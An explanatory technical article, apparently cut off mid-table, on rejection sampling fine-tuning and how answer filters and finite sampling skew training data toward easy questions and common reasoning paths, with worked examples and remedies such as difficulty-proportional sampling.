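# Rejection sampling fine-tuning: how filtering a model's own solutions skews the training data and loses correct but unusual reasoning

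## What rejection sampling fine-tuning is and how a run proceeds

Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on solutions that a language model wrote. The developer samples several solutions to each question, keeps those that pass a filter, usually a check of the final answer, and trains a model to reproduce them. The method suits mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check answers. Some developers also use RFT to mean reinforcement fine-tuning, a different method.

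The name comes from statistics, as Lambert explains in *Rejection Sampling*. When statisticians cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution, they sample from a simpler one and discard the draws that fail a test. In RFT, the model's outputs are the simpler distribution and good solutions are the complicated one.

### Models, samples and graders

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary, where T is the sampling temperature. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, with scores 2 and 0. The first token has a probability of 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5, and 73% at T = 2. Low temperatures therefore give much the same solution every time, while high ones give more variety and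 more mistakes. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it yields a single solution per question.

Pre-training on a huge body of text gives the model its general ability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on a smaller set of questions, each paired with a response worth imitating. SFT adjusts the model to lower the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the response. Lowering this loss raises the probability of each response token, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss weights all response tokens equally, whether they express the key idea or are only a matter of phrasing.

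For reasoning tasks, the response is a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps before giving an answer. The sequence of steps is called the reasoning path.

When a question has a known correct answer, called the reference answer, the filter can use an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) uses a checker on a counting task that takes the last whole number on a line marked as the answer. If that fails, the checker looks for a number in a box, then for any number in the text. The number must match the reference exactly. For computer programs, the filter runs a set of test cases instead. Where no rule can decide, as with translation or advice, developers use a reward model, a trained model that scores each response. Many reward models learn from people's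 choices between pairs of responses.

### The steps of a run

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) named RFT in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and their run shows the usual order of steps. They used LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. In a made-up problem of that kind, Lena buys three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8 pencils, and the model must work out how many she has left. The reference answer is 28.

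A run begins with choosing the questions. Yuan and colleagues reused the training questions of GSM8K because good new problems are much harder to write than to solve, and their attempts to generate new ones had brought little or no gain. However, Lambert warns that reusing every question from the earlier fine-tuning can cause overfitting, where the model fits its training questions more and more closely without getting better at new ones.

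Next the developer draws K solutions to each question, where K varies between studies. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA on the human-written solutions, then drew 100 per question at a temperature of 0.7. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, drew 32 for each mathematics problem and 64 for each programming problem, and Chaudhry drew 192. Suppose K is 4 for the pencil question. Two solutions do the same arithmetic in different words, computing 3 × 12 = 36 and then 36 − 8 = 28. Another subtracts the 8 pencils from the first box, which leaves 4, and adds the 24 in the other two to get 28. The last adds 3 and 12, subtracts 8 and gets 7.

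The filter drops the 7. Yuan and colleagues also recomputed each equation in Python and rejected any path with a miscalculation. A reward model scores each response instead of marking it right or wrong, so the developer also needs a selection rule, which affects how many responses each question contributes. Lambert gives an example with five questions and four scored responses to each. Keeping the best response per question covers all five questions, while keeping the five best of all twenty responses takes two from one question and none from another.

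The next step is to remove duplicates. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, which cut the correct solutions per question from about 53 to about five for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In the pencil example, this rule removes one of the two multiply-and-subtract solutions and leaves two solutions in total. Chaudhry used a far looser rule that removed only exact copies.

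The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the solutions that remain. Yuan and colleagues added these to the human-written solutions and used the combined set to fine-tune the original pre-trained LLaMA rather than the fine-tuned model that had produced the samples. Accuracy on the GSM8K test questions rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model but did not improve for the 33-billion-parameter model.

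Singh and colleagues write the training objective as the average of r(x, y) · log p(y | x), where r is 1 for a solution that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. When r is 0, the whole term is zero, so the model neither learns from a rejected solution nor is pushed away from it. This applies equally to nonsense and to correct solutions that the filter rejects by mistake.

### From STaR to RFT

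This procedure was in use before it was called rejection sampling fine-tuning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples and had it write one solution to each training question by greedy decoding. They kept the solutions with correct answers, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and had the new model attempt the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

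It stops rising because a question the model never solves contributes nothing to the next round. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a method they called rationalization. For each failed question, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked it for reasoning that led there, and deleted the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the loop reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to answer directly. On GSM8K, hints raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and even with them the model trained on less than 29% of the questions.

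They also tried sampling more solutions at temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7, but this made the models worse. More of the solutions reached a correct answer through bad reasoning, which the models then learned. In later work with stronger models, Yuan et al. and Singh et al. both sampled at 0.7 and improved their models.

In 2023 researchers extended the loop beyond questions with a single right answer. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, drew K responses to each prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, fine-tuned the current model on those responses and repeated the process. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used a similar method for machine translation. Because sampling takes the most compute, they drew one large batch and fine-tuned on it several times, raising the score a translation needed each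 time. Yuan and colleagues' RFT, from the same summer, is the simplest version, with one batch, one filter and one round of training. Singh and colleagues then simplified ReST to a pass-or-fail filter and ran it for several rounds on larger models.

### Whose solutions, how many rounds, which model

Training a model on its own solutions is called self-training, but the samples can also come from a stronger teacher. Singh and colleagues found that the small version of Google's PaLM 2 did better when fine-tuned on the large version's solutions than on its own. They think this is probably because the large model had solved more of the questions. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), on recommending items to users, pools verified successes from several specialised teachers. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a teacher writes K chains of thought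 for each case. The filter keeps the chain that most raises the probability of the correct item, or none if no chain raises it.

Running more rounds can improve accuracy more than sampling more solutions in a single round. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Singh and colleagues reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. These differences are small, and on the programming problems, a smaller set, the second round lowered test accuracy. They suspect overfitting.

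When a run has several rounds, each round can train either the latest model or the original one. Dong et al. and Gulcehre et al. trained the latest model, while Zelikman et al. went back to the original to avoid overfitting. Singh et al. tried both on programming problems. Accuracy on the task was about the same, but restarting from the original model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data.

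### RFT before and between rounds of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) can use the same answer checker. It samples solutions from the current model, makes the better-scoring ones more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely, and repeats this with the updated model hundreds or thousands of times. RFT samples once or a few times and trains only on the solutions that pass the checker. Chaudhry compared the two on the same 73 questions, using GRPO, an RL method that scores each solution relative to others for the same question. RL reached 77.8% on the test questions and RFT 66.9%, no better than the model before training, at 67.3%. Three rounds of RFT recovered 3.2 points of the gap. The comparison covers only one synthetic counting task and one 4-billion-parameter model, so the size of the gap may differ for other tasks and models.

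Recent reports more often describe combining RFT with RL than choosing between them. When RFT is used as a warm-up, RL starts from a model that already produces usable attempts. In *T²PO* (2026), which trains models to act over many turns, the base model attempts the tasks, and one pass of fine-tuning on its high-scoring attempts reduces malformed actions before RL starts. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on weather reporting, includes a similar warm-up that uses at most two successful attempts per question.

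RFT can also sit between two rounds of RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, made this arrangement well known. DeepSeek trained a model with RL, sampled solutions from it, kept about 600,000 correct ones that also met readability rules, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then fine-tuned its original base model on the mixture and ran RL again. It also trained six smaller models on the same data, using the large one as teacher. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba followed this procedure for its larger Qwen 3 models.

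*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), by Tencent Robotics X, the Hy Vision Team and Futian Laboratory, documents a run of this kind. The model takes images and text and reasons about physical tasks, such as where a robot should grasp a mug. Its developers began with supervised fine-tuning that included a few tens of thousands of verified chains of thought, enough to establish the format. A first stage of RL then made the model a competent reasoner. Next, they had it write four solutions to each query in a large pool of examples that had contained only answers, without reasoning.

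Each solution had to reach a set score on the reward function from the RL stage. A language model acting as critic also rejected reasoning that was incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. The developers favoured queries on which the surviving solutions agreed, because they took agreement as a sign of sound reasoning and thought a single success might be luck. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the resulting set of about one million examples, together with the remaining direct-answer data. They did not continue from the RL model because they considered its outputs too narrow by then. They judged one round sufficient and followed it with a second stage of RL. The finished model averaged 65.6 on 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for the strongest rival of similar size, but this result reflects the whole pipeline and not the RFT stage alone.

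### What a filter gets wrong, and what a run loses

A false negative is a correct response that the filter rejects, such as a solution that ends with "28 pencils" when the checker accepts only "28". A false positive is a response that the filter accepts although its answer is wrong or its reasoning is invalid, such as a solution that gets 28 by adding 12 and 16 for no reason. False positives with invalid reasoning are more likely on multiple-choice questions because, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, a random guess among five options is right about 20% of the time.

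The pass rate is the share of a model's samples on one question that are correct. Three of the four pencil solutions are correct, so the pass rate there is 75%. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples solves a question, averaged over questions. If eight attempts are enough to solve 60 questions out of 100, pass@8 is about 60%. For a single question with pass rate p, the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a pass rate of 10%, four samples include a correct solution only 34% of the time, so a run that draws four, as the Hy-Embodied developers did, would yield nothing to keep on about two thirds of such questions.

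An RFT run therefore underrepresents hard questions and can lose some entirely. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 questions were hard for the model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions kept, and five questions supplied none. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) deliberately excludes every question on which all samples fail, to avoid training on tasks far beyond the model's current ability.

The other loss is harder to see, because the question stays in the data and only a way of solving it disappears. An unusual path is a valid way to solve a question, but one the model rarely produces. Taking the 8 pencils out of the first box might be one. If the model does that once in a hundred attempts, the path has about a 4% chance of appearing in four samples and about a 63% chance in a hundred. A sampled solution that uses it must still pass the filter.

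## What the filter does to the training distribution

A calculation explains both the shortage of hard questions and the loss of unusual paths. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model answers question x with solution y, and let a(x, y) be the probability that the filter accepts that solution. An answer checker follows fixed rules, so its a is either 1 or 0. If the developer draws K solutions, the kept data contain K · p(y | x) · a(x, y) copies of y on average. Summing over all solutions gives an average of K · Z(x) kept solutions for the question, where Z(x) is the share of samples the filter accepts. For a perfect checker, which accepts every correct solution and nothing else, Z(x) is the pass rate.

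### How much data each question supplies

When every question gets the same number of samples, K, that number cancels out. On average, a question's share of the data is roughly its pass rate divided by the sum of all pass rates.

Suppose this time that the model solves the pencil problem in 90% of samples. It multiplies and subtracts in 86% of samples, and takes the 8 pencils out of the first box in 4%. The remaining 10% are wrong. The only other question in the set is harder, with a pass rate of 10%.

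| | Pencil problem | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Solutions kept from 8 samples, on average | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of keeping none from 8 samples | almost 0 | 0.43 |
| Solutions kept from 64 samples, on average | 57.6 | 6.4 |
| Chance of keeping none from 64 samples | almost 0 | 0.001 |
| Share of the kept data | 90% | 10% |

Sampling 64 solutions per question instead of 8 almost removes the risk that the harder question drops out of the training data. It does not change the balance between the two questions, because nine out of ten kept solutions still answer the easier pencil problem.

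The balance matters because fine-tuning counts every kept solution equally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways of averaging gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's parameters. The paper is about RL, but the same arithmetic applies to the first update of an RFT run. The first method adds up the gradients of all correct solutions and divides by the number of samples. This raises the average pass rate, and the harder question gets a ninth of the weight of the pencil problem. The second divides by each question's number of correct solutions instead, which raises the average logarithm of the pass rate. Both questions then count equally, provided that each has at least one correct solution. With eight samples, the harder question has a correct solution only 57% of the time, so its average weight is 0.57, compared with almost 1 for the pencil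 problem. Extra samples do improve the balance under this second method, and with 64 both weights are close to 1.

### Which solutions survive within a question

Within one question, solution y makes up, again on average, a share q(y | x) = p(y | x) · a(x, y) / Z(x) of the kept data. With a perfect checker, a is 1 for every correct solution, so filtering divides all their probabilities by Z(x) and keeps their ratios the same. A perfect checker therefore does not, by itself, favour common reasoning over unusual reasoning. Multiplying and subtracting is 21.5 times as common as the first-box path both before and after filtering, and the two paths now make up 95.6% and 4.4% of the data.

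In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) take this filtered distribution, q, as the ideal target for training a model to reason. They point out that of all distributions containing only correct solutions, q is the closest to the original model, p. Closeness here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(r ‖ p) = Σ r(y) log(r(y)/p(y)), which is zero when r and p are identical and positive otherwise. On correct solutions p equals Z · q, where Z is the probability that the original model produces a correct solution, so any distribution r that contains only correct solutions satisfies D(r ‖ p) = D(r ‖ q) − log Z. Since log Z does not depend on r, the divergence reaches its minimum only when r = q.

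The leftover distance, −log Z, is 0.1 for the pencil problem and 2.3 for the harder question (using natural logarithms). The model therefore has to change more on the harder question, even though that question supplies less data.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the kept samples follow the probabilities of whichever model produced them, multiplied by the filter. If a teacher writes the solutions, the data preserve the teacher's ratios. Temperature also matters because it changes the sampler's probabilities. Suppose the two pencil paths diverge at a single token. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the odds between them to the power 1/0.7, so the first-box path goes from 21.5 times less likely than the other path to about 80 times less likely, before any filtering. The calculations below assume a temperature of 1.

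These shares are averages, and a real run draws a limited number of samples, so it can miss a rare path entirely. Each sample has a 0.04 probability of taking the first-box path. The probability that no sample takes it is 0.72 with 8 samples and 0.07 with 64, although its expected share is 4.4% in both cases.

If the checker wrongly rejects "28 pencils", and the model ends half of its first-box solutions that way and all its other solutions with "28", the first-box path's accepted probability falls from 0.04 to 0.02. The total for the question falls from 0.90 to 0.88, so the path's share of accepted solutions drops from 4.4% to 2.3%. Its chance of missing from the kept data rises to 0.85 with 8 samples and 0.27 with 64. None of this shows in the run's headline numbers, because the acceptance rate falls by only two percentage points.

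The same error can affect a whole question. If the answer to the harder question is a fraction and the checker rejects half of the correct solutions because of how the fraction is written, the question yields on average 0.4 solutions from 8 samples instead of 0.8, and the chance that it yields none rises from 43% to 66%.

False positives also do more damage on hard questions. Suppose 2% of samples on each question reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, in addition to the valid solutions. These samples make up about 2% of the kept data for the pencil problem but about 17% for the harder question, which has far fewer valid solutions.

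### Why fine-tuning fits the filtered distribution

A model trained on the kept solutions takes on their proportions. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument. Let q now be the distribution of the training data and p that of the model being trained. The average fine-tuning loss on a question equals the divergence D(q ‖ p) plus the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is. Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so lowering the loss means lowering the divergence, which reaches its minimum when the model's distribution matches the data's exactly.

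In the pencil problem, suppose the model already answers correctly every time and only has to divide its probability between the two correct paths. The loss is 0.18 if it gives the first-box path 4.4%, 0.21 at 1%, and 0.28 at 20%. The loss grows without limit as the path's probability approaches zero. Kruszewski and colleagues note that this direction of the divergence penalises a model for leaving out any part of the target. They argue that RL in effect minimises the reverse, D(p ‖ q), which penalises the model heavily for wrong answers but only lightly for abandoning some of the correct ones.

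Over a whole training set, the loss is a weighted sum of one such divergence per question, where each weight is the question's share of the data. The skew between questions does harm because real training stops short of a perfect fit. If the model could fit everything perfectly, every divergence would be zero whatever its weight, and a question with a 10% share would be learned as well as one with 90%. Only questions with no kept solutions would be left out.

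### Why a second round should change nothing

Suppose the developer uses a fixed checker, draws unlimited samples and fits them exactly. After the first round, the model's distribution is q, and everything it writes passes the checker. In the second round the filter removes nothing, so the kept data again follow q. Filtering twice multiplies p by a², which equals a when a is 0 or 1. Because the fit is exact, the result is q whether the developer fine-tunes the latest model or the original.

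The argument also applies to a flawed checker, as long as its rules stay the same. The first round removes the first-box solutions that end in "28 pencils". The fitted model then always writes "28" on that path, so later rounds remove nothing more from it and the path stays at 2.3% from then on.

Only the mixture of questions changes. Both pass rates are now 100%, so the pencil problem and the harder question would each supply half of the second round's data. In actual runs, the mixture shifts the other way. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) found in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* that solutions to hard questions grew scarcer over the rounds, so such runs must break at least one of the conditions.

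Smaller gains in later rounds are not enough to show that the distribution has narrowed. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) repeated the whole loop in four independent training runs on a task with a free automatic checker. On the easier of two sets of problems, pass@8 rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder set, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. The model had not become a worse sampler, and on the easier set the paper attributes the slowdown to the base model running out of problems it could solve. Under ideal conditions, the second round would have produced no gain. One likely reason it did is incomplete fitting in the first round.

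If the data narrow from round to round, the cause must be random acceptance, ranking, finite samples, imperfect fitting or low sampling temperature. Even with a perfect checker, two ideal rounds at temperature 0.7 would take the first-box path from 1/21.5 as likely as its rival to about 1/520 as likely.

### Random acceptance and ranking

Suppose that the filter accepts every multiply-and-subtract solution but accepts each first-box solution with probability one half, whatever its notation. The first round looks the same as with the notation rule. But the model cannot learn to write first-box solutions that always pass, so the odds of a first-box solution halve in every round.

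| Share of the first-box path | Fixed notation rule | Accepted half the time at random |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker, for comparison | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| After round 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| After round 2 | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| After round 3 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| After round 4 | 2.3% | 0.3% |

In general, n rounds with unlimited samples and exact fitting leave a distribution proportional to p · aⁿ. Each round multiplies the odds between two paths by the ratio of their acceptance probabilities. If the filter accepted both paths half the time, it would waste samples but leave the odds unchanged. A language model acting as critic can be a random filter of this kind, since it may give different verdicts on the same text.

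Developers can also make acceptance random on purpose. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates a classical result for a filter that accepts a sample with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r is the sample's reward, r_max is an upper limit on rewards, and a smaller α makes the filter stricter. The accepted samples follow the distribution that maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, weighted by α. Substituting this acceptance probability for a in p · aⁿ shows that n rounds with the same settings have the same effect as one round with α divided by n, so each added round makes the filter effectively stricter.

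*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a similar result about selection in general: repeatedly retraining a model on data curated by a reward model ends up maximising the expected reward. This is desirable if the reward measures only correctness. But if two reasoning paths are both correct and one scores slightly higher for its layout, the other eventually disappears. Keeping only the best-scoring of N samples tends to have the same effect, even with a perfectly consistent reward model, because each round compares the solutions again.

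### Finite samples

A limited number of samples narrows the distribution even when the filter treats all correct solutions alike. Suppose two correct paths are equally likely and a round keeps eight solutions. The split is exactly four to four only 27% of the time. Otherwise, the model trains on an uneven mixture and samples from that mixture in the next round. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares this process with Pólya's urn, where drawing a ball adds more of the same colour, so early luck reinforces itself. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares it with genetic drift, the random change of gene frequencies in a small population, and distinguishes it from checker errors. Both papers study RL, but RFT has the same weakness in each round.

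The first-box path starts with 4.4% of the correct solutions. In 72% of runs with eight samples, it is missing from the first round's data, and a model that fit those data exactly would never produce it again. In the other 28%, it makes up about 16% of the data on average. Its average share across all runs is still 4.4%, so sampling noise is not biased against the path. But a developer has only one run, and that run will probably leave the path out.

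The standard model of genetic drift predicts how fast diversity, the chance that two randomly drawn solutions use different paths, is lost over several rounds. If each round keeps n solutions and the model fits them exactly, expected diversity falls by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round. After five rounds, about half is left with n = 8 and about 92% with n = 64. Restarting each fine-tuning from the original model, as Zelikman and colleagues did, does not undo this loss, because the new data still come from the latest model.

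A real language model can retain a path that is missing from one question's data, because the same kind of step may appear in the solutions to other questions it trains on. The figures above are therefore closer to a worst case for any given n.

Huang and colleagues prove a related result for models with shared parameters. They consider a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples without a filter. The expected update to the parameters is zero, but the expected entropy of the model's output falls if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. Concavity here means that a move in one direction lowers entropy more than the opposite move raises it. A single update can still raise entropy, for instance when the model draws a rare response.

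The reverse experiment penalised every sampled response. The theory predicts that expected entropy falls here too, through rare but especially large drops, and the experiment produced such drops. Noise can therefore reduce diversity even though a typical update increases it by penalising a common response. The concavity condition limits where the theory applies, and a developer cannot easily check it for a large model.

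### Imperfect fitting

Exact fitting is the least realistic of the conditions, because a developer stops after a few passes over the data. In a very simple model, each solution path has one adjustable score, and the formula used for tokens, at a temperature of 1, turns the scores into probabilities. One step of training changes each score in proportion to q − p, the gap between the path's share of the data and its current probability. The gap is 0.956 − 0.86, or about 0.096, for multiplying and subtracting, and 0.044 − 0.04, or about 0.004, for the first-box path.

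The common path's score therefore rises 21.5 times as much, and a full-sized step widens the odds from 21.5:1 to about 23.6:1. If training continued on the same data, the odds would return to 21.5:1 as the loss approached its minimum. A developer who stops early and draws new samples starts the next round from the wider odds.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) analyses the extreme case in which the model draws new samples after every tiny step. In its equations for STaR, the log odds of one correct path a over another, b, grow at the rate (p_a − p_b)/ρ, where p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two paths and ρ is the total probability of all correct paths. The more probable path keeps gaining until it has all the probability. For GRPO, the paper finds a rate of zero, so only sampling noise changes the odds. An actual STaR or RFT run trains on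 a stored batch of solutions in each round, so its effect lies between STaR's collapse onto one path in the extreme case and an exact fit to the filtered distribution, which leaves the odds between correct paths unchanged.

Even unlimited training cannot produce an exact fit if the model cannot represent the filtered distribution. Suppose the model is a bell curve and the filter removes every value below a cutoff. The best-fitting bell curve for the remaining values still extends below the cutoff, so the next round removes more values and the curve moves again. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies a fixed family of models whose parameters are re-estimated each round. It proves that one round is not enough in this setting, even with a perfect verifier and infinitely many samples, because each round moves the estimate only part of the way towards a point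 that the verifier determines. Large language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, so this limit probably matters less for them than early stopping.

### What the Markov-chain analysis proves

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* that several training methods push the probability of unusual but valid reasoning towards zero. They model reasoning as a Markov chain, a random sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state stands for one statement in the reasoning, and the first stands for a type of question. From any state, a few next steps are likely, and some others are possible but much less likely. A path is easy if all its steps are likely, and hard otherwise.

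Bu and colleagues give comparing numbers as one example. A model can correctly decide whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing the digits from left to right or by working out the values arithmetically. They call both paths valid for this type of question, but only the arithmetic path is correct for deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0.

The theorem covers the RL methods GRPO, REINFORCE and PPO, and a version of RAFT, all without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Enough training pushes the probability of every valid hard path below any threshold above zero, so the model almost always fails on the instances that only hard paths can solve. In the proof, where an easy and a hard path separate, the easy step leads to a correct answer more often. Each update therefore widens the gap between the probabilities of the two steps, and the effect compounds.

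The analysis assumes that the easy step is correct more often. It sets the probability that a valid path solves a random instance equal to that path's share among all valid paths in the original model. In the pencil example, multiplying and subtracting would solve 95.6% of instances and the first-box path 4.4%, which is a severe form of random acceptance. One ideal round of filtering would raise the odds against the first-box path from 21.5 to 1 to about 460 to 1, and a second would raise them to almost 10,000 to 1. The theorem is compatible with the argument that a second round changes nothing, because that argument requires the filter to give each solution to a question the same verdict every time.

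The verdict is random here because the model in the analysis is given only the type of question, so its choice of path can't depend on whether the instance contains a sum. A real language model is given the whole question and can learn to calculate when there is a plus sign. If only the hard path solves an instance, a perfect checker would keep only solutions that use it. The theorem is therefore most relevant to questions that look alike but need different methods.

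To keep the mathematics tractable, Bu and colleagues also assume that the original model matches the chain exactly, that every transition has its own parameter, and that training follows the exact average gradient, without sampling noise. They also treat the correctness of each path as independent of the others. They acknowledge that paths share parameters in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so training on one path may strengthen or weaken another. Whether hard paths still vanish in a transformer depends on how the network represents them.

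The theorem's version of RAFT also differs from ordinary RFT. It differentiates through the sampling as well as the loss, which multiplies the update for each step by 1 + log p, where p is the step's probability. This factor is negative when p is below about 37%, so training on a correct solution can make an unusual step in it less likely. RFT fine-tunes on stored solutions and has no such factor. Its first update has the same form as REINFORCE, so the REINFORCE part of the theorem applies better to RFT, though that part still assumes fresh samples at every step.

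In a small simulation, Bu and colleagues trained on a task with one easy path and three hard ones. The hard paths' share of valid solutions fell from 27% before training to 3.5% with REINFORCE and 2.4% with RAFT. Yet pass@30 on this task hardly differed between methods, ranging from 0.65 to 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original model. Pass@30 fell much more on a second task, which shared some intermediate states with the first but was not used in training. On that task, it was 0.95 for the original model and between 0.35 and 0.48 after REINFORCE, RAFT or PPO.

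## Dividing samples between easy and hard questions

When every question gets the same number of samples, each question's share of the kept data rises with its pass rate, so easy questions supply more of the data than hard ones. Developers can correct this imbalance by drawing more samples for hard questions or by giving the model hints that help it solve them. Both methods have raised test accuracy in experiments since 2024, though extra sampling has done little for models that were already strong in mathematics.

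### How uneven the data become

MetaMathQA, a synthetic dataset for training models in mathematics, shows the imbalance. For its answer augmentation part, GPT-3.5 wrote several new solutions to each training question in MATH, and a filter kept those with the right final answer. Human graders had already sorted the MATH questions into five levels of difficulty, and *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted the solutions that remained at each level. Level 5, the hardest, had the most questions, yet 51.1% of them ended up with no new solution, and only 10.5% of all solutions were to Level 5 questions. The bias is milder on GSM8K, where a model can solve most questions within a few attempts.

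Problems still vary widely in difficulty for newer models. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) sampled solutions to the DeepMath problem set from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model. The model solved about 40% of the problems on almost every attempt and about 18% on almost none. If every problem were sampled equally often, the first group would supply at least half of the kept solutions and the second almost none.

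The questions trained on least tend to be the same from round to round. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, counted how often each question entered the training data over ten rounds of STaR on a set of science questions. Hard questions entered once or twice, while easy ones entered 10 to 13 times. On average over six datasets, 72.4% of the questions in the least-trained quarter and 91.2% of those in the most-trained quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later.

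Ding and colleagues use the term "tail narrowing" for the shrinking share of hard questions and rare solutions. They compared models' own solutions with the original training data in difficulty, length and perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The self-generated data contained fewer problems from the upper difficulty levels of MATH. Its solutions were shorter, most of them around 200 tokens, and the texts with the highest perplexity were largely missing. The difficulty comparison is the most direct evidence of tail narrowing. People write differently from models, so length and perplexity would still differ somewhat even if every question supplied the same number of solutions.

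Ding and colleagues also measured four models' accuracy on GSM8K over several rounds, including an initial round of fine-tuning on human-written solutions. The largest gain came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per question, three of the four models did worse than they had after the initial round. The researchers then added the human-written solution for every question on which all samples had failed, and accuracy improved for every model and number of samples tested. Missing questions therefore seem to explain part of the plateau. The test doesn't show how much, because the human solutions may also have introduced ideas that the models lacked.

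The pattern extends to models that read images. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, trained Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct for five rounds on its own solutions to 7,980 mathematics questions with images. In a run with four samples per question, the share of the data from questions the model always solved grew, while the share from questions it solved only once shrank. Some of this shift is ordinary progress, because a question moves from the second group to the first when the model learns to solve it every time.

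The change in solution length is harder to dismiss. In the first round, harder questions had longer solutions. By the fifth, solutions to the hardest questions had shrunk by 56.5% to an average of 136 tokens, the shortest of any difficulty level, while solutions to the easiest questions had hardly changed. Some accepted responses had fewer than ten tokens and no reasoning.

### Sampling until each question has enough solutions

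Tong and colleagues' 2024 remedy sets a target number of correct solutions per question instead of a fixed number of attempts. Their Uniform rule continues sampling until each question has 40 correct solutions. Their Prop2Diff rule makes the target proportional to the question's fail rate, which is the share of incorrect answers in a first batch of samples, and the hardest questions get 192 solutions. It keeps at least one solution for every question, since a strictly proportional target could leave the easiest with none. Correct solutions from the first batch count towards the target, so measuring difficulty adds little extra sampling.

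A question with pass rate p needs k/p samples on average to yield k correct solutions. The table shows the rules applied to the pencil problem, which has a pass rate of 90%, and to the harder question from the previous section, which has a pass rate of 10%. In the table, the Prop2Diff target is 192 times the fail rate.

| Rule | Pencil problem: samples drawn and kept | Harder question: samples drawn and kept | Harder question's share of the data |
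|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling, 64 each | 64 drawn, 58 kept | 64 drawn, 6 kept | 10% |
| Uniform | 44 drawn, 40 kept | 400 drawn, 40 kept | 50% |
| Prop2Diff | 21 drawn, 19 kept | 1,728 drawn, 173 kept | 90% |

Prop2Diff exactly reverses the original imbalance in this example, but it requires far more sampling. At a pass rate of 0.1%, even Uniform would need 40,000 samples for a single question. Tong and colleagues therefore cap the number of samples per question and keep whatever correct solutions they have found when a question reaches the cap.

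Tong and colleagues had reason to expect that their sampler, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, would eventually solve most questions. It solved about 90% of a set of 500 MATH test questions with a little over 100 attempts at each, and more than 99% with enough attempts. With a cap of 2,048 attempts per question, over 90% of the training questions reached the Uniform target, using about 5 million samples in total. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million samples to do the same. Tong and colleagues ultimately went above 95%, which took about 150 million samples and 160 GPU-days on Nvidia A100 chips. They suspect that 85% or 90% would have worked almost as well with much less sampling.

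Each rule produced about 590,000 solutions to the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. For comparison, Tong and colleagues built a set of the same size by equal sampling, then fine-tuned four models on each set. The averages below cover six mathematics tests.

| Model | MATH: equal sampling | MATH: Uniform | MATH: Prop2Diff | Average: equal sampling | Average: Uniform | Average: Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
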